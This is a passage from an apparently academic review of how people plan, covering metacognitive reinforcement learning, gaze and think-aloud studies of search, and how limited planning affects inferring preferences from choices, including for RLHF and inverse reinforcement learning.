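He and Lieder propose that people discover strategies through *metacognitive reinforcement learning*. In this account, people learn by trial and error to solve the metalevel problem of what to click and when to stop, just as they learn which actions bring rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning.

Researchers have proposed two main ways that practice and feedback could change a person's strategy. In *value learning*, the person learns to predict how many points each click will bring, based on features such as the circle's distance from the start. After each result, they adjust the prediction by a fraction of the error, called the learning rate. If they expected 10 points and got 18, a learning rate of 0.25 would raise the prediction to 12.

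In *policy-gradient learning*, the person doesn't need to predict points. A planning operation that leads to a good result simply becomes more likely in similar situations. The main model of this kind uses an algorithm called REINFORCE. As in the microscope, a strategy is a set of feature weights w that the softmax rule turns into probabilities. The difference is that the weights change after every trial:

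w ← w + α · Σ γᵗ⁻¹ · Gₜ · ∇ ln P(cₜ | bₜ)

Here α is the learning rate, γ is the discount rate, cₜ is the planning operation at step t, and bₜ is what the person knew at the time. Gₜ is the total reward from step t onwards. Changing the weights in the direction of the last term makes the same operation more likely.

Suppose the only feature is "is the circle an end?", with a weight of 0. On the six-path web, the person starts with 13 equally likely options, six of which are ends. They open an end and later earn 20 points. The last term, the feature's value for the chosen click minus its average over all the options, is 1 − 6/13 = 0.54. With a learning rate of 0.01, this click raises the weight by 0.01 × 20 × 0.54 = 0.11. The probability of starting with an end on the next trial rises from 46% to 49%. If the person had lost 20 points, the probability would have fallen to about 43%. The decision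 to stop leads to a separate, similar update.

The formula above is the usual form of REINFORCE. He and Lieder print it with the reward for the single operation in place of Gₜ. Read literally, their version would credit each click only with its fee, so good results could never make clicking more likely.

Learning is also difficult because the reward comes only at the end of a trial, after several clicks. Some versions therefore add a *pseudo-reward*, an internal signal that a click was informative. It is the value of the best plan after the click minus the value of the old plan, both judged with the new information. If someone plans to go left and finds a −48 there, the old plan is now worth −48, while another route is still worth 0 on average. The pseudo-reward is 0 − (−48) = 48, even though the click revealed a loss.

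### Which account fits best?

The evidence has shifted from value learning towards policy gradients. *How do people learn how to plan?* (2019) found that a value-learning model captured people's average learning curve, but individuals seemed to learn in several ways. In the experiment on how much to plan, REINFORCE models, which use policy gradients, fit best for 137 of 193 people. Models with and without pseudo-rewards did about equally well. *What are the mechanisms underlying metacognitive learning in the context of planning?* (2023) compared 86 models on data from earlier experiments and also favoured models in which strategies change gradually along a gradient.

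For the discovery experiment, He and Lieder compared two REINFORCE models with three alternatives. One learns which of the 79 known strategies earns the most. Another repeats earlier planning operations out of habit, regardless of the results. The third doesn't learn.

Learning models described an estimated 90% of people best. In a comparison among only the learning models, REINFORCE accounted for 61% of people, habit for 39%, and choosing among known strategies for less than 1%. The last figure is low partly because the 79 known strategies don't include the new one.

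Surprisingly, people who fitted the habit model best scored slightly higher than those who fitted the main REINFORCE model best. He and Lieder found a likely explanation in the search records. Of the 121 people in the habit group, 21 opened every circle early on, quickly learned how the web worked, and then switched to the best strategy. Their behaviour hardly changed after that, which looks like habit, so the habit model fitted them best even though it gives the wrong explanation of how they learned.

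REINFORCE can discover the new strategy when researchers tune its settings for that purpose. But when they fit the settings to people's clicks and then simulate learning with them, the model discovers the strategy more slowly than people do.

In a follow-up, He and Lieder (2025), in *Individual differences in the cognitive mechanisms of planning strategy discovery*, tried to close this gap with three additions:

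- **Pseudo-rewards**, as described above.
- **A personal cost or benefit of effort**, since some people dislike thinking hard and others enjoy it.
- **Deliberate stopping**, where the person works out what they would earn by stopping now instead of learning this from experience.

For about 70% of people, a model with at least one addition fit better than the plain version. The estimated shares were 30% for pseudo-rewards, 35% for effort and 9% for deliberate stopping. People in the first two groups scored higher than everyone else, but by less than 2 points per trial, against a standard deviation of about 34. None of the additions brought the model's rate of discovery significantly closer to people's.

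The most obvious thing missing from REINFORCE is sudden insight, since it changes its weights step by step. Sudden insight would also be hard to explain by *proceduralization*, the idea that skills become faster and less effortful with practice. *Metacognitive Skill Learning* (2026), a dissertation that applies this idea to skills such as controlling attention and emotions, predicts large early gains that gradually level off. An average learning curve could have this shape even if each person switched strategies abruptly, as long as most people switched early. Testing either account therefore requires looking at when each person changes strategy, not just at the group average.

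## Following gaze and speech while people plan

Each click in Mouselab-MDP uses up points or time, which may change how people plan. It discourages them from looking far ahead. Clicking also makes parts of planning easier than they are in the head, because an opened circle keeps its number on display and a person can jump to the end of a route without first working out how to get there. For a 2024 study, Frederick Callaway, who helped create Mouselab-MDP, and his colleagues built a planning task around eye movements instead.

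### A planning task for the eyes

The screen shows 11 places arranged in a circle and joined by arrows. Each place leads either to two others or nowhere, which gives six possible routes. The longest route has three to five steps. Moving to a place wins or loses 1, 2, 4 or 8 points, but the number appears only while the person is looking at that place. People have 15 seconds to plan a route and click through it, and they can't undo a move.

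The arrows and rewards change on every trial, so people can't rely on what they learned earlier. The positions in the circle are random, so two places side by side on the screen may be far apart on the map. People therefore can't spot a good area at a glance and have to keep track of how to reach each place.

The analysis covers 2,585 trials from 28 students at New York University. The researchers dropped another 200 trials, about 7% of the total, because time ran out. People may have been looking unusually far ahead on those trials, so the results could slightly understate how far people search.

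People took the best route on 63% of trials and earned 75% of the available points. Always moving to the better of the next two places would have earned 73%, so looking further ahead gained them very little.

### Where people looked next

After looking at one place, people looked next at one of its *children* (the places it leads to) 38% of the time, at its *sibling* (the alternative to it) 17% of the time, and at its *parent* (the place before it) 12% of the time. For a driver who has just looked at the toll on the coast road, the harbour is a child, the hill road is the sibling and the starting point is the parent. All three moves were more common than expected by chance. The remaining third of looks went elsewhere on the map.

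The researchers then asked when people continue along a path and when they abandon it. If people prune, as Huys and colleagues proposed, a large loss should make them much more likely to abandon the path. People were less likely to continue after a lower reward, but the effect was weak and roughly linear, with no special aversion to large losses.

Depth in the tree mattered much more than the last reward. The fitted coefficients are 0.019 for each extra point of reward and −1.076 for each extra step into the tree, apparently in log-odds. If someone has a 50% chance of continuing after a reward of 0, that chance would be about 46% after a reward of −8 and 54% after a reward of 8. Being one step deeper would cut it from 50% to about 25%. The chance of continuing fell smoothly with depth, even for individual people, whereas most models of depth limits assume a strict cutoff.

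Callaway and colleagues suggest that people may acquire a habit of pruning only when the rewards stay the same from trial to trial, as they did in the study by Huys and colleagues. The size of the losses can't explain the difference, because −8 is slightly more extreme relative to the other rewards here than −140 pence was in that study.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Researchers have proposed two search algorithms from computer science as models of human planning: best-first search and *Monte Carlo tree search*, which is well known from programs that play Go.

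Monte Carlo tree search plans by simulating many journeys, called *rollouts*. Each rollout starts from the current state and moves forwards one step at a time. The algorithm keeps a running average of the results for each action and uses these averages to steer later rollouts. At each state, the standard version picks the action with the highest value of

average result so far + c·√(ln N / n)

N is the number of rollouts that have passed through the state, n is the number of those rollouts that took this action, and c sets how strongly the algorithm favours actions it has rarely tried.

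Suppose the driver's first rollout along the coast ends at the beach, for a total of −3. Five rollouts through the hills then reach the village three times and the lake twice, for an average of 3.8. With c = 10, the coast road scores −3 + 10·√(ln 6 / 1) = 10.4, and the hill road scores 3.8 + 10·√(ln 6 / 5) = 9.8. The next rollout therefore follows the coast again and may reach the harbour.

In a shorter paper on the same data, Callaway and colleagues set out what each algorithm predicts about gaze.

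| | Monte Carlo tree search | Best-first search | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| After leaving a path | Return to the current state and start again | Go to any unseen place whose parent they have seen | 37% of jumps went to places one step away, 56% to places further ahead |
| Looking at a place again | Often | Never | 41% of looks |
| Rewards that guide search | Those already found further along | Those collected on the way | Both, but the second effect was weak |
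| Preference for new information | Favour places with fewer looks | Favour places never seen | Favoured unseen places, but further looks made little difference |

Jumps to places one step away from the current state could still be the start of a new rollout, because people may see where the first arrows lead without looking directly at that state. The 56% of jumps that went further ahead are harder to reconcile with Monte Carlo tree search. Best-first search can't explain why people looked back so often.

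Callaway and colleagues suggest that people use a hybrid of the two algorithms, but they didn't build such a model or test it against the data. Most of their results are averages across participants, which could look like a hybrid even if some people used one algorithm and the rest used the other. Fitting both algorithms to each person's gaze would help distinguish these possibilities.

### Discounting, or not looking?

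People's choices suggested that they cared much less about later rewards than immediate ones. The researchers estimated how strongly immediate and later rewards influenced which way people moved, first using every reward on the map and then only the rewards the person had looked at.

| Rewards included | Weight of immediate reward | Weight of future rewards | Future relative to immediate |
|---|---|---|---|
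| All | 0.336 | 0.192 | 57% |
| Only those the person had looked at | 0.462 | 0.435 | 94% |

People gave nearly full weight to future rewards they had looked at. Most of the apparent discounting came from rewards they never looked at. Before their first move, people looked at each place one step away 1.55 times on average, but at each place five steps away 0.26 times.

In the driving example, gaze data could therefore help distinguish discounting from pruning by showing whether the driver looked at the harbour before choosing the village.

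The 94% figure is also a conservative estimate of people's patience, because it groups all future rewards together. Ordinary discounting compounds with each step, so the rate per step would be closer to 100%.

However, the second analysis could exaggerate the weight of future rewards. Suppose someone already prefers the left branch and looks further along it to plan their next moves. If unseen rewards count as zero, this extra looking tends to raise the left branch's calculated value, because the calculation assumes that the person will take the best continuation they have seen. For two ends with random rewards, the better one is worth about 2.6 points on average. The future rewards would then seem to have drawn the person to the left branch, when the person looked at them because they already preferred that branch.

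The result also doesn't explain why people looked at so few distant rewards. They may have run out of time or memory, or they may not have cared much about what lay far ahead. An experimenter could separate these explanations by controlling which distant rewards people see and measuring how much each one affects their choices.

People were also more likely to move to a place the more often they had looked at it, whether it held a gain or a loss. This is hard to explain with many models of choice, in which every look at an option adds evidence about its value, so repeated looks at a loss of 8 should make people less likely to go there. The researchers tentatively suggest that people remember the rewards but lose track of the arrows, and look at places again to find their way around the map. If so, the number of looks is a poor measure of how much a reward matters to someone.

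### How far gaze answers the objection

Tracking gaze removes the fee and nearly all the physical effort of clicking. But this display also hides the rewards and shows them one at a time, so it may still change how people plan. The random layout and the time limit add further demands. *Problem difficulty and waiting time shape the level of detail* (Eluchans and Pezzulo, 2026) reports that both factors affect people's visual strategies in planning.

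Callaway and colleagues expect critics to object that eye movements in their task reflect information search rather than planning. They reply that much everyday planning combines the two, as when people use a map to plan a route or a calendar to schedule a meeting. This is a good defence of using gaze to study planning, but it applies less well to hiding the numbers a person isn't looking at, because the whole of a map stays visible while someone reads it.

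### Tracing a route through a maze

A maze that people can see all at once avoids most of this problem. In *Eye movements reveal spatiotemporal dynamics of visually-informed planning in navigation*, Zhu, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2022) put 13 people in five virtual arenas, ranging from an open field to a maze. On each trial, people looked for a banana that vanished a fifth of a second after they found it, then travelled to where it had been. They could see over the walls, so the possible routes stayed in view. Their successful routes were only about 1.1 times as long as the shortest possible.

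Before setting off, people spent 66% of the time looking at or near the banana's location. They spent less of their time on it in the more complex arenas, where they looked more at the passages that mattered for the route. The researchers defined the relevance of a passage as

relevance = |V(start, passage open) − V(start, passage blocked)|

where V is minus the length of the shortest route to the goal. If blocking a gap would lengthen the shortest route from 10 metres to 25, its relevance is 15. A gap that no good route uses has a relevance of 0.

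In the most complex arena, the median relevance of people's gaze before they moved was 0.14, on a scale where the most relevant passage scores 1. When the researchers recalculated relevance for a randomly chosen goal, the median was 0.006. So people were looking at what mattered for that trip, not just at prominent parts of the maze.

People's eyes also made *sweeps* along the route they later took, moving more than ten times as fast as the people themselves travelled. Some sweeps ran forwards from the person and others backwards from the goal.

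| | Before moving | While moving |
|---|---|---|
| Time spent on backward sweeps | 5.6% | 1.9% |
| Time spent on forward sweeps | 5.2% | 10.5% |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that people do most of their initial planning by sweeping backwards from the goal. The table supports this only weakly, since backward and forward sweeps were about equally common before people moved. The first sweep was more likely to run backwards if it came before the person moved, but people had just found the banana, so their eyes were already at the goal end of the route.

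Even so, people made backward sweeps much more readily than in the road trip task, where they almost always searched forwards. A likely reason is that a visible corridor is as easy to follow backwards as forwards.

### Subgoals

Once people in the maze were moving, they tended to look at the next turn. As they reached it, they often looked ahead to the one after. Zhu and colleagues interpret the turns as *subgoals*, intermediate targets that divide a long plan into shorter ones. But people also need to look at a turn to steer around it, so this pattern would probably appear even if they had planned the whole route in advance.

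In *Gaze dynamics prior to navigation support hierarchical planning*, Gordon, Chuang and Pezzulo (2026) separated planning from steering. Their 34 participants wore virtual-reality headsets and studied each of 33 maps from above for 15 seconds. The map disappeared for five seconds, and then participants had 30 seconds to steer a boat through the landscape. Two goals were hidden among three or six marked locations, so a good plan had to allow for some locations being empty.

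If people plan hierarchically, they should first choose goals and subgoals and then work out the routes between them. Gordon and colleagues found that people began with large eye movements and short looks. They then made smaller eye movements and longer looks, and their gaze moved closer to the route they would eventually take. After the first few seconds, their gaze also drifted back towards the starting point. The researchers see this as evidence that people plan hierarchically and in both directions.

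The evidence for hierarchy is suggestive at best. The researchers expected an ordinary forward search to become finer over time too. A plan that starts with the goals should draw people's gaze there early, but people looked closest to the goals in the middle of the planning period. People may also scan any unfamiliar picture broadly before examining the details. A control group that studied the maps for a memory test, with no journey to plan, would show how much of the pattern comes from planning.

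The researchers also tested which features of a map best predicted where people looked. They measured the distance between the predicted and actual gaze patterns, so lower numbers mean better predictions.

| Feature | Distance from actual gaze |
|---|---|
| Places where a blockage would most change distances to the goals across the whole map | 16.5 |
| Shortest routes, weighted by how many goals are visible from them | 17.5 |
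| Places where a blockage would most change the shortest routes | 17.6 |
| Places where a blockage would most change the distance from the start to a goal | 23.8 |
| The possible goals themselves | 25.8 |

Gordon and colleagues conclude that critical passages predict gaze best, in line with the maze study. But the fourth measure, which is most like the one in the maze study, did much worse than the other two based on blockages. It may work less well when people don't know which goals are real. People looked at the goals far more than chance would predict, despite the poor result in the last row. The scoring penalises a prediction that concentrates on a few small spots when people also look elsewhere.

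Compared with the least successful third of participants, the most successful third were quicker to look at the first goal they would collect and at the nearest place from which they could work out where both goals were. The least successful third spent more time early on looking at the first fork in the route.

To estimate how far ahead people planned, the researchers checked whether each person's gaze best matched the shortest route through one, two, three or four possible goals. Gaze matched the four-goal route on 30.1% of trials for the top group and 26.7% for the bottom group, a small difference. Planning for more goals was linked to better performance mainly on the most complex maps.

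### Testing a model of planning against gaze

Gaze can also provide an independent test of a model fitted to choices. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) did this in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, using a board game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 grid, trying to get four in a row. The whole board is always visible.

The researchers' model estimates how good a position is by counting patterns such as three pieces in a row, though it sometimes leaves a pattern out. It searches possible continuations using best-first search and prunes moves that look poor. When the researchers fitted it to some of a person's moves, it predicted 40.8% of that person's other moves exactly.

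Ten people played against a computer while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. The researchers fitted the model to each person's moves and recorded which squares its search visited. The pattern of these squares correlated at 0.54, on average, with the pattern of squares the person looked at.

The correlation between players' gaze and the model's search is encouraging because the researchers had not used gaze to fit the model. They also found that parts of the search several moves ahead contributed to the correlation, which makes it less likely that players and the model plan differently and merely favor the same good squares. However, the comparison ignores order, and someone who looks at a square could be considering it as their next move, their opponent's reply or a move much later in the game. The test is therefore much better at showing which squares people consider than which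 algorithm they use.

According to the model, people planned about four to six moves ahead, and further ahead as they gained experience. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* treats a closely related model as describing expert players, because its search depth is based on people who had played for hours. The paper contrasts it with a model of newcomers that uses simpler judgements and a shallower search.

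Van Opheusden and colleagues note that a planning depth of four to six moves contradicts what players said informally about their own planning. They point out that the model plans the first few moves concretely and later ones only loosely, and that it often keeps searching after its decision has stopped changing. Players might not notice or mention vague thoughts about later moves.

### Thinking aloud

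In a *think-aloud* study, people say whatever comes to mind while they work on a problem. Researchers can use the transcripts to come up with new hypotheses as well as to test existing ones. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, for example, credited the transcripts they used in their early research on problem solving with the idea of *means-ends analysis*, in which a person looks for a difference between the current situation and the goal, and then for an action that would reduce it. If that action isn't possible yet, making it possible becomes a subgoal.

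Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon later argued that people can report what they are currently paying attention to without changing how they think, although putting it into words may slow them down. Asking people to explain or justify their thoughts is more likely to change their thinking, because it makes them consider things they would otherwise have ignored. Reports given afterwards are also less reliable, since people may forget what they thought or fill in the gaps with a plausible story.

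Even a good verbal report is incomplete, because people don't say everything they consider and some steps may be too fast or automatic to put into words. Someone who never mentions an option may still have thought about it.

*Talk it out* (2025) compared speaking during a task with speaking afterwards in complex verbal assessments. Participants found it easier and more natural to speak during the task, and preliminary results suggest that this can also yield richer data.

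### Turning speech into search records

Think-aloud studies used to be very small because people had to transcribe and code every recording by hand. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) automated both steps. They asked 640 people to think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players use basic arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers.

Suppose the numbers are 3, 4, 6 and 10. Someone might say, "10 minus 6 is 4, so I have 3, 4 and 4. 4 plus 4 is 8, and 3 times 8 is 24." The researchers represent this as a path through a graph, in which each point is the set of numbers still available:

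{3, 4, 6, 10} → {3, 4, 4} → {3, 8} → {24}

Someone who starts with "I have a 3, so I need an 8" has set a subgoal, which the graph shows as a backward link from {24} to {3, 8}. The graph serves the same purpose as a search record in Mouselab-MDP.

A speech-recognition model transcribed the recordings, and a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote code that built each graph. A separate program checked the graphs for errors such as wrong sums and sent faulty ones back for correction. Processing 4,947 trials took under two hours and cost $74. At the speed of the human coders, it would have taken 816 hours.

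To measure accuracy, two of the researchers coded 50 trials by hand. They compared graphs by counting the changes needed to turn one into another, adjusted for the graphs' size. All seven language models they tested agreed with the human coders significantly less than the humans agreed with each other, though the best models came close. The graphs are probably good enough for averages over thousands of trials, but less reliable as a record of any one person's reasoning.

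People solved only 20% of the problems that required division, compared with 59% of the others. The recordings showed that a common reason for failure was overlooking division. Of those who failed a problem that required it, 47% never mentioned trying to divide. Final answers alone couldn't have shown whether people had overlooked division or had tried it and made a mistake.

People set subgoals on only 9% of trials. They solved 65% of problems when they set one subgoal, 53% when they set none, and 47% when they set several. These patterns became weaker or non-significant when the researchers used graphs from two other language models, which made more errors. Problems with an obvious subgoal may be easier, so the comparison doesn't show that setting a subgoal helped.

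The same approach can produce data on less structured problems. *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (2025) describes 1,346 transcripts from 236 people who thought aloud about story problems, diagnoses and case analyses. Such transcripts are much harder to turn into search records because these problems have no fixed set of moves. Even in the Game of 24, the graphs cannot represent a remark like "There has to be some multiplication here."

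### Does speaking change the plan?

Wurgaft and colleagues also tested for reactivity by having 60 other people play without thinking aloud.

| | Thinking aloud | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 49% | 53% |
| Average time | 125.1 seconds | 117.7 seconds |

The difference in time is statistically significant, while the difference in problems solved narrowly misses the usual threshold (p = 0.067). The same problems tended to be hard for both groups. The researchers conclude that thinking aloud may slow people down, but they found no evidence that it changes which problems people find easy. They also cite a review of 94 studies that found no evidence that thinking aloud changes behaviour, although a 1989 study had found that it can.

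This is reassuring but not conclusive, because people could change how they search without changing which problems they find hard. Large numbers and awkward divisions cause trouble for almost any method. The researchers also excluded 1,240 of the 6,400 think-aloud trials because the recordings contained nothing relevant. People may fall silent when a problem is hard or when the answer comes to them at once, so excluding those trials could bias the results in either direction.

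### Comparing clicks, gaze and speech

In the gaze task, 52% of looks were at a new place whose parent the person had already seen, 41% were at places they had seen before, and the other 7% or so must have been at new places whose parent they had not seen. So about 88% of first looks (52 out of 59) followed the arrows forwards. In Mouselab-MDP with equal stakes everywhere, the corresponding figure for clicks was 92.4%. This comparison is rough because the planning tasks differed. The preference for forward search doesn't seem to depend on clicking, although the random layout of the gaze task may have encouraged it by making the arrows hard to follow in any other way.

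The methods give less consistent results about how rewards guide the search. On the 17-state web, 81.5% of clicks were on a route with the highest expected total. In the gaze task, the total reward along a path had only a weak effect on where people looked. Clicking may make people more systematic, as Lohse and Johnson found when they compared Mouselab with eye tracking for one-off choices. But memory could also explain the difference, because opened circles stay open in Mouselab-MDP.

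A better test would give people the same maps in four versions. In the first, clicks would reveal rewards permanently, and in the second, the rewards would disappear again after each click. In the third, gaze would reveal the rewards, and in the fourth, all rewards would stay visible. Some people in each version would think aloud. If making the rewards disappear removed most of the difference between clicks and gaze, memory would be the likely cause of that difference. The fully visible version would show whether hiding the rewards changes which routes people take, and the think-aloud recordings might show whether people who choose the same route reached it in different ways.

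## What a choice reveals about preferences depends on how the person planned

In the planning experiments described so far, researchers knew what people wanted, because they paid them in points or money. In preference learning, the choices are known and the preferences are not. To get from one to the other, a learner runs an observation model backwards with Bayes' rule:

P(θ | choice) ∝ P(θ) × P(choice | θ)

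Here θ stands for the person's preferences, P(θ) is how plausible they seemed before the choice, and P(choice | θ) is the observation model.

The usual observation model is the softmax rule, applied to the full value of each option. Researchers call this *Boltzmann rationality* or noisy rationality. With two options, it reduces to

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[V(A) − V(B)]))

Developers use the same formula to train language models on people's comparisons of two outputs. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that they usually treat β as one fixed number for how noisy the feedback is overall.

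V counts every consequence of an option, including consequences that the person never considered.

### One choice under different assumptions

Suppose route A gives 2 points now and −6 later, while route B gives −1 now and 4 later. A person weights later outcomes by w, which is 0 or 1 with equal prior probability, and chooses A. With β = 1, the probabilities of this choice are as follows.

| Person | Score of A | Score of B | Probability of taking A |
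|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't care about later outcomes (w = 0) | 2 | −1 | 0.953 |
| Cares and looked at them (w = 1) | −4 | 3 | 0.0009 |
| Cares but never looked (w = 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.953 |

The last row counts unseen outcomes as zero, which makes sense if gains and losses are equally likely.

An observer who assumes full look-ahead compares the first two rows and calculates the probability that the person doesn't care as 0.953 / (0.953 + 0.0009) = 0.999.

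Now suppose a search record shows that the person never inspected the later outcomes. Only the first and last rows are then relevant, and they are identical, so the choice leaves the probability at 0.5.

Not looking at later outcomes is also evidence about a person's preferences. People who don't care about those outcomes have little reason to inspect them, just as a bargainer set on an even split has no reason to uncover the later sums. Suppose people who don't care skip the later outcomes with probability 0.9, people who do care skip them with probability 0.3, and the two groups are equally common. Then the probability that someone who skips them doesn't care is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 0.75.

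An observer without a search record can still use these two rates. Someone who cares takes A with probability 0.3 × 0.953 + 0.7 × 0.0009 = 0.286, which gives 0.77.

| What the observer knows or assumes | Probability that the person doesn't care |
|---|---|
| Everyone looks ahead | 0.999 |
| This person looked ahead, and the skipping rates are 0.9 and 0.3 | 0.993 |
| No search record, same skipping rates | 0.77 |
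| This person didn't look, same skipping rates | 0.75 |
| This person didn't look, and both groups skip equally often | 0.50 |

The rates 0.9 and 0.3 are made up, and the answer depends heavily on them. If 80% of the people who care skipped the later outcomes instead of 30%, perhaps because they were short of time, the 0.75 would fall to 0.53. Conclusions from real data can change in the same way. In the gaze task, most of people's apparent discounting disappeared when the analysis included only rewards they had looked at.

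### Adding up the possible strategies

In general, the observer needs the probability of the search record and the choice together, summed over every planning strategy S that the person might have used:

P(record, choice | θ) = Σ P(S | θ) × P(record | S, θ) × P(choice | record, θ)

The first term is the probability that someone with these preferences uses strategy S. The second is the click model, which includes θ because preferences can affect when a strategy stops. For example, a person who stops at the first good route needs some standard for what counts as good. The third term is the softmax rule applied to what the person has seen, with average values used for anything unseen.

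Without a search record, the observer also has to sum over all the records each strategy could have produced. On a large web, this means simulating each strategy many times.

The third term relies on the assumption that a strategy affects the choice only through the information it reveals, which is false for someone who opens a box and ignores the contents.

Other papers also model search and preferences together. *Inverse Active Sensing* (2020) infers people's preferences by modelling how they decide when timeliness matters. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) uses only people's choices. It first tests whether the choices are consistent with weighing the cost of information against its benefits, then estimates both the person's utilities and that cost. Its theory assumes that the analyst knows the true state of the world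 on each trial and observes infinitely many trials in each environment.

### Why choices can't supply the missing model

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that an observer cannot learn both a person's planning strategy and their preferences from the same choices without further assumptions. They describe a person as a reward function plus a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a *policy*, a rule for what to do in each state. They then suppose that the observer knows the person's policy perfectly.

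Even this observer can't rule out any reward function, because some planner will always turn it into the observed policy. For someone who always takes route A, all of these explanations fit:

- The person takes the most rewarding action, and whatever they do is rewarding.
- The person takes the least rewarding action, and whatever they do is unrewarding.
- The person wants nothing and acts on reflex.

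Watching the person in more environments doesn't necessarily help, because the same explanations cover whatever they do there.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule out the three above. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and these three contain almost nothing else, so they are about as short as an explanation can be. Simplicity can't even settle whether a person likes or hates something, because reversing both the planner and the rewards leaves behaviour unchanged and adds little more than two minus signs to the program.

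A realistic explanation would need extra detail about human biases, so it is probably longer than the three above. Armstrong and Mindermann give only an informal argument for this last step.

They conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, meaning assumptions about planning or rewards that observation alone can't justify. In their notation, the probability of a policy given a reward function is a sum over planners, which is undefined until someone assigns each planner a probability. Process tracing might supply those probabilities.

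The theorem also applies to search records, because clicks are behaviour too. Clicks alone can't rule out, for example, that people inspect outcomes in order to find the worst one. In a planning experiment, however, the researcher sets the rewards. If people want the money they are paid, their clicks show how they plan for a known goal. That they want the money is still a normative assumption, but a mild one.

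### How much a wrong model matters

No observation model will be exactly right, so it matters how quickly errors in the inferred preferences grow with errors in the model. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging and one encouraging result about this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*.

When actions are continuous, such as how hard to press a pedal, a person can behave almost exactly as the model assumes and still have very different preferences from those the learner infers. In one example, someone picks a number between 0 and 1, and a preference parameter θ makes numbers near 1 more attractive as it rises. If the person picks 0.99, a learner that assumes softmax choice infers that θ is high. But suppose people with a θ below 0.001 are a billion times more likely than softmax predicts to pick a number in a tiny interval around 0.99. If the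 interval is narrow enough, their overall behaviour hardly differs from softmax, yet a pick of 0.99 now suggests a θ near 0. This case is contrived, because the extra probability has to be exactly where the observed choice fell.

The encouraging result is that, under certain conditions,

expected squared error in the preferences ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the person and the model

The divergence is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The constant c describes how sharply the fit worsens as the preference parameters move away from their best values. The main condition is that c is above zero for both the person and the model. This roughly means that an action that becomes less attractive as a parameter rises must not become attractive again as the parameter rises further.

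Limited planning can violate this condition. In the worked example, someone who never looks at later outcomes takes A with probability 0.953 whatever their w, so changing w doesn't worsen the fit. c is therefore zero, and the guarantee no longer holds.

Even where the guarantee holds, it can be too loose to be useful. Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for a person who discounts the future more than the model assumes. With two actions, rewards of up to 6 points, an assumed discount factor of 0.9 and a true factor of 0.5, the bound is 2 × 2 × 6 × 0.4 / (0.1 × 0.5) = 192, which is too high to rule anything out.

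Their experiments used simulated grids with a goal of unknown value and a nearer stopping point worth 1. The results are more reassuring, because the error in the goal's inferred value grew gradually as the simulated people became more short-sighted.

The researchers also collected data from ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. Players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a policy to imitate the players, then shifted the learner's model of the players step by step from near-optimal play towards this imitation. As they did so, the learner's estimate of the pad's location became more accurate.

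This test is favourable because each step mixes in more of the right answer. A more realistic improvement, such as adding a depth limit, might fix one error but leave another that had been cancelling it out.

*Human irrationality* (2021) reports that assuming softmax when people plan in another way can lead to poor inferences about their preferences. In its simulations, using the wrong model harmed inference far more than the kind of irrationality affected it. In one grid, a simulated person who could see at most four steps ahead went to a nearby reward because a distant one was beyond that range. A softmax learner would treat this as evidence that the distant reward wasn't much better.

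A planner's irrationality sometimes helped the learner infer preferences, provided that the learner knew what kind of irrationality it was. A perfect planner takes the better route every time, whether it is better by 1 point or by 10, but the learner can estimate how close two routes are in value from how often a noisy planner takes the worse one.

Adding more parameters to softmax doesn't always solve the problem. Banerjee and colleagues simulated 100 trips by a driver who paid too much attention to some objects and too little to others. They then fitted rewards, softmax noise, a rate of random choices and a discount rate together, but the fitted model still didn't capture the driver's behaviour. They had looked for a scenario where this would happen, so the simulation doesn't show how common the problem is. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*,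 Skalse and Abate (2024) work out exactly how far behaviour can depart from each of the standard observation models before the inferred rewards become wrong.

### Learners that expect limited planning

Some researchers have built particular human failings into the observation model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) allows for false beliefs and for *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of an outcome d steps away by 1 + kd. If k = 1 and each step is a day, $100 now is worth more than $110 tomorrow (100 against 55), but $110 in 31 days is worth more than $100 in 30 days (3.4 against 3.2). People who discount this way may change their minds as an outcome gets closer.

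In the main example from Evans and colleagues, someone walking to a vegetarian cafe passes a donut shop and gives in to temptation. Over three trips, this person gets donuts twice and reaches the cafe once. A learner that assumes the person is time-consistent infers a preference for donuts. Their learner, which allows for time inconsistency, gives a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the cafe. This is not far from even, which seems right for three trips. To check the approach, the researchers asked people to explain the same walks, and their explanations were similar to the learner's. This shows that the learner interprets behaviour much as people do, but not that either interpretation is correct.

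*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models limited search more directly. Its simulated planner examines a limited number of states, follows the most promising partial plan and then plans again. The limit is random and averages 38 states at the paper's main settings. In one maze, the planner wastes a key getting closer to a blue gem and can no longer reach it, but the learner still infers that the gem was the goal.

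Eight people also guessed the goals behind ten paths, six of which were inefficient or failed. Their guesses correlated at 0.89 with the learner's and at 0.51 with a softmax learner's.

The accuracy results are less one-sided. The plain softmax learner often failed to finish its calculations, so the researchers also tested a version that knew in advance which states the paths would visit. Three-quarters of the way along the paths, this version identified the true goal more often than the limited-search learner in all four test domains (80% against 74% in the maze with keys, for example). One-quarter of the way along, the limited-search learner was ahead in three of the four. Much of its advantage over plain softmax therefore seems to come from needing less computation, not from a better model of planning.

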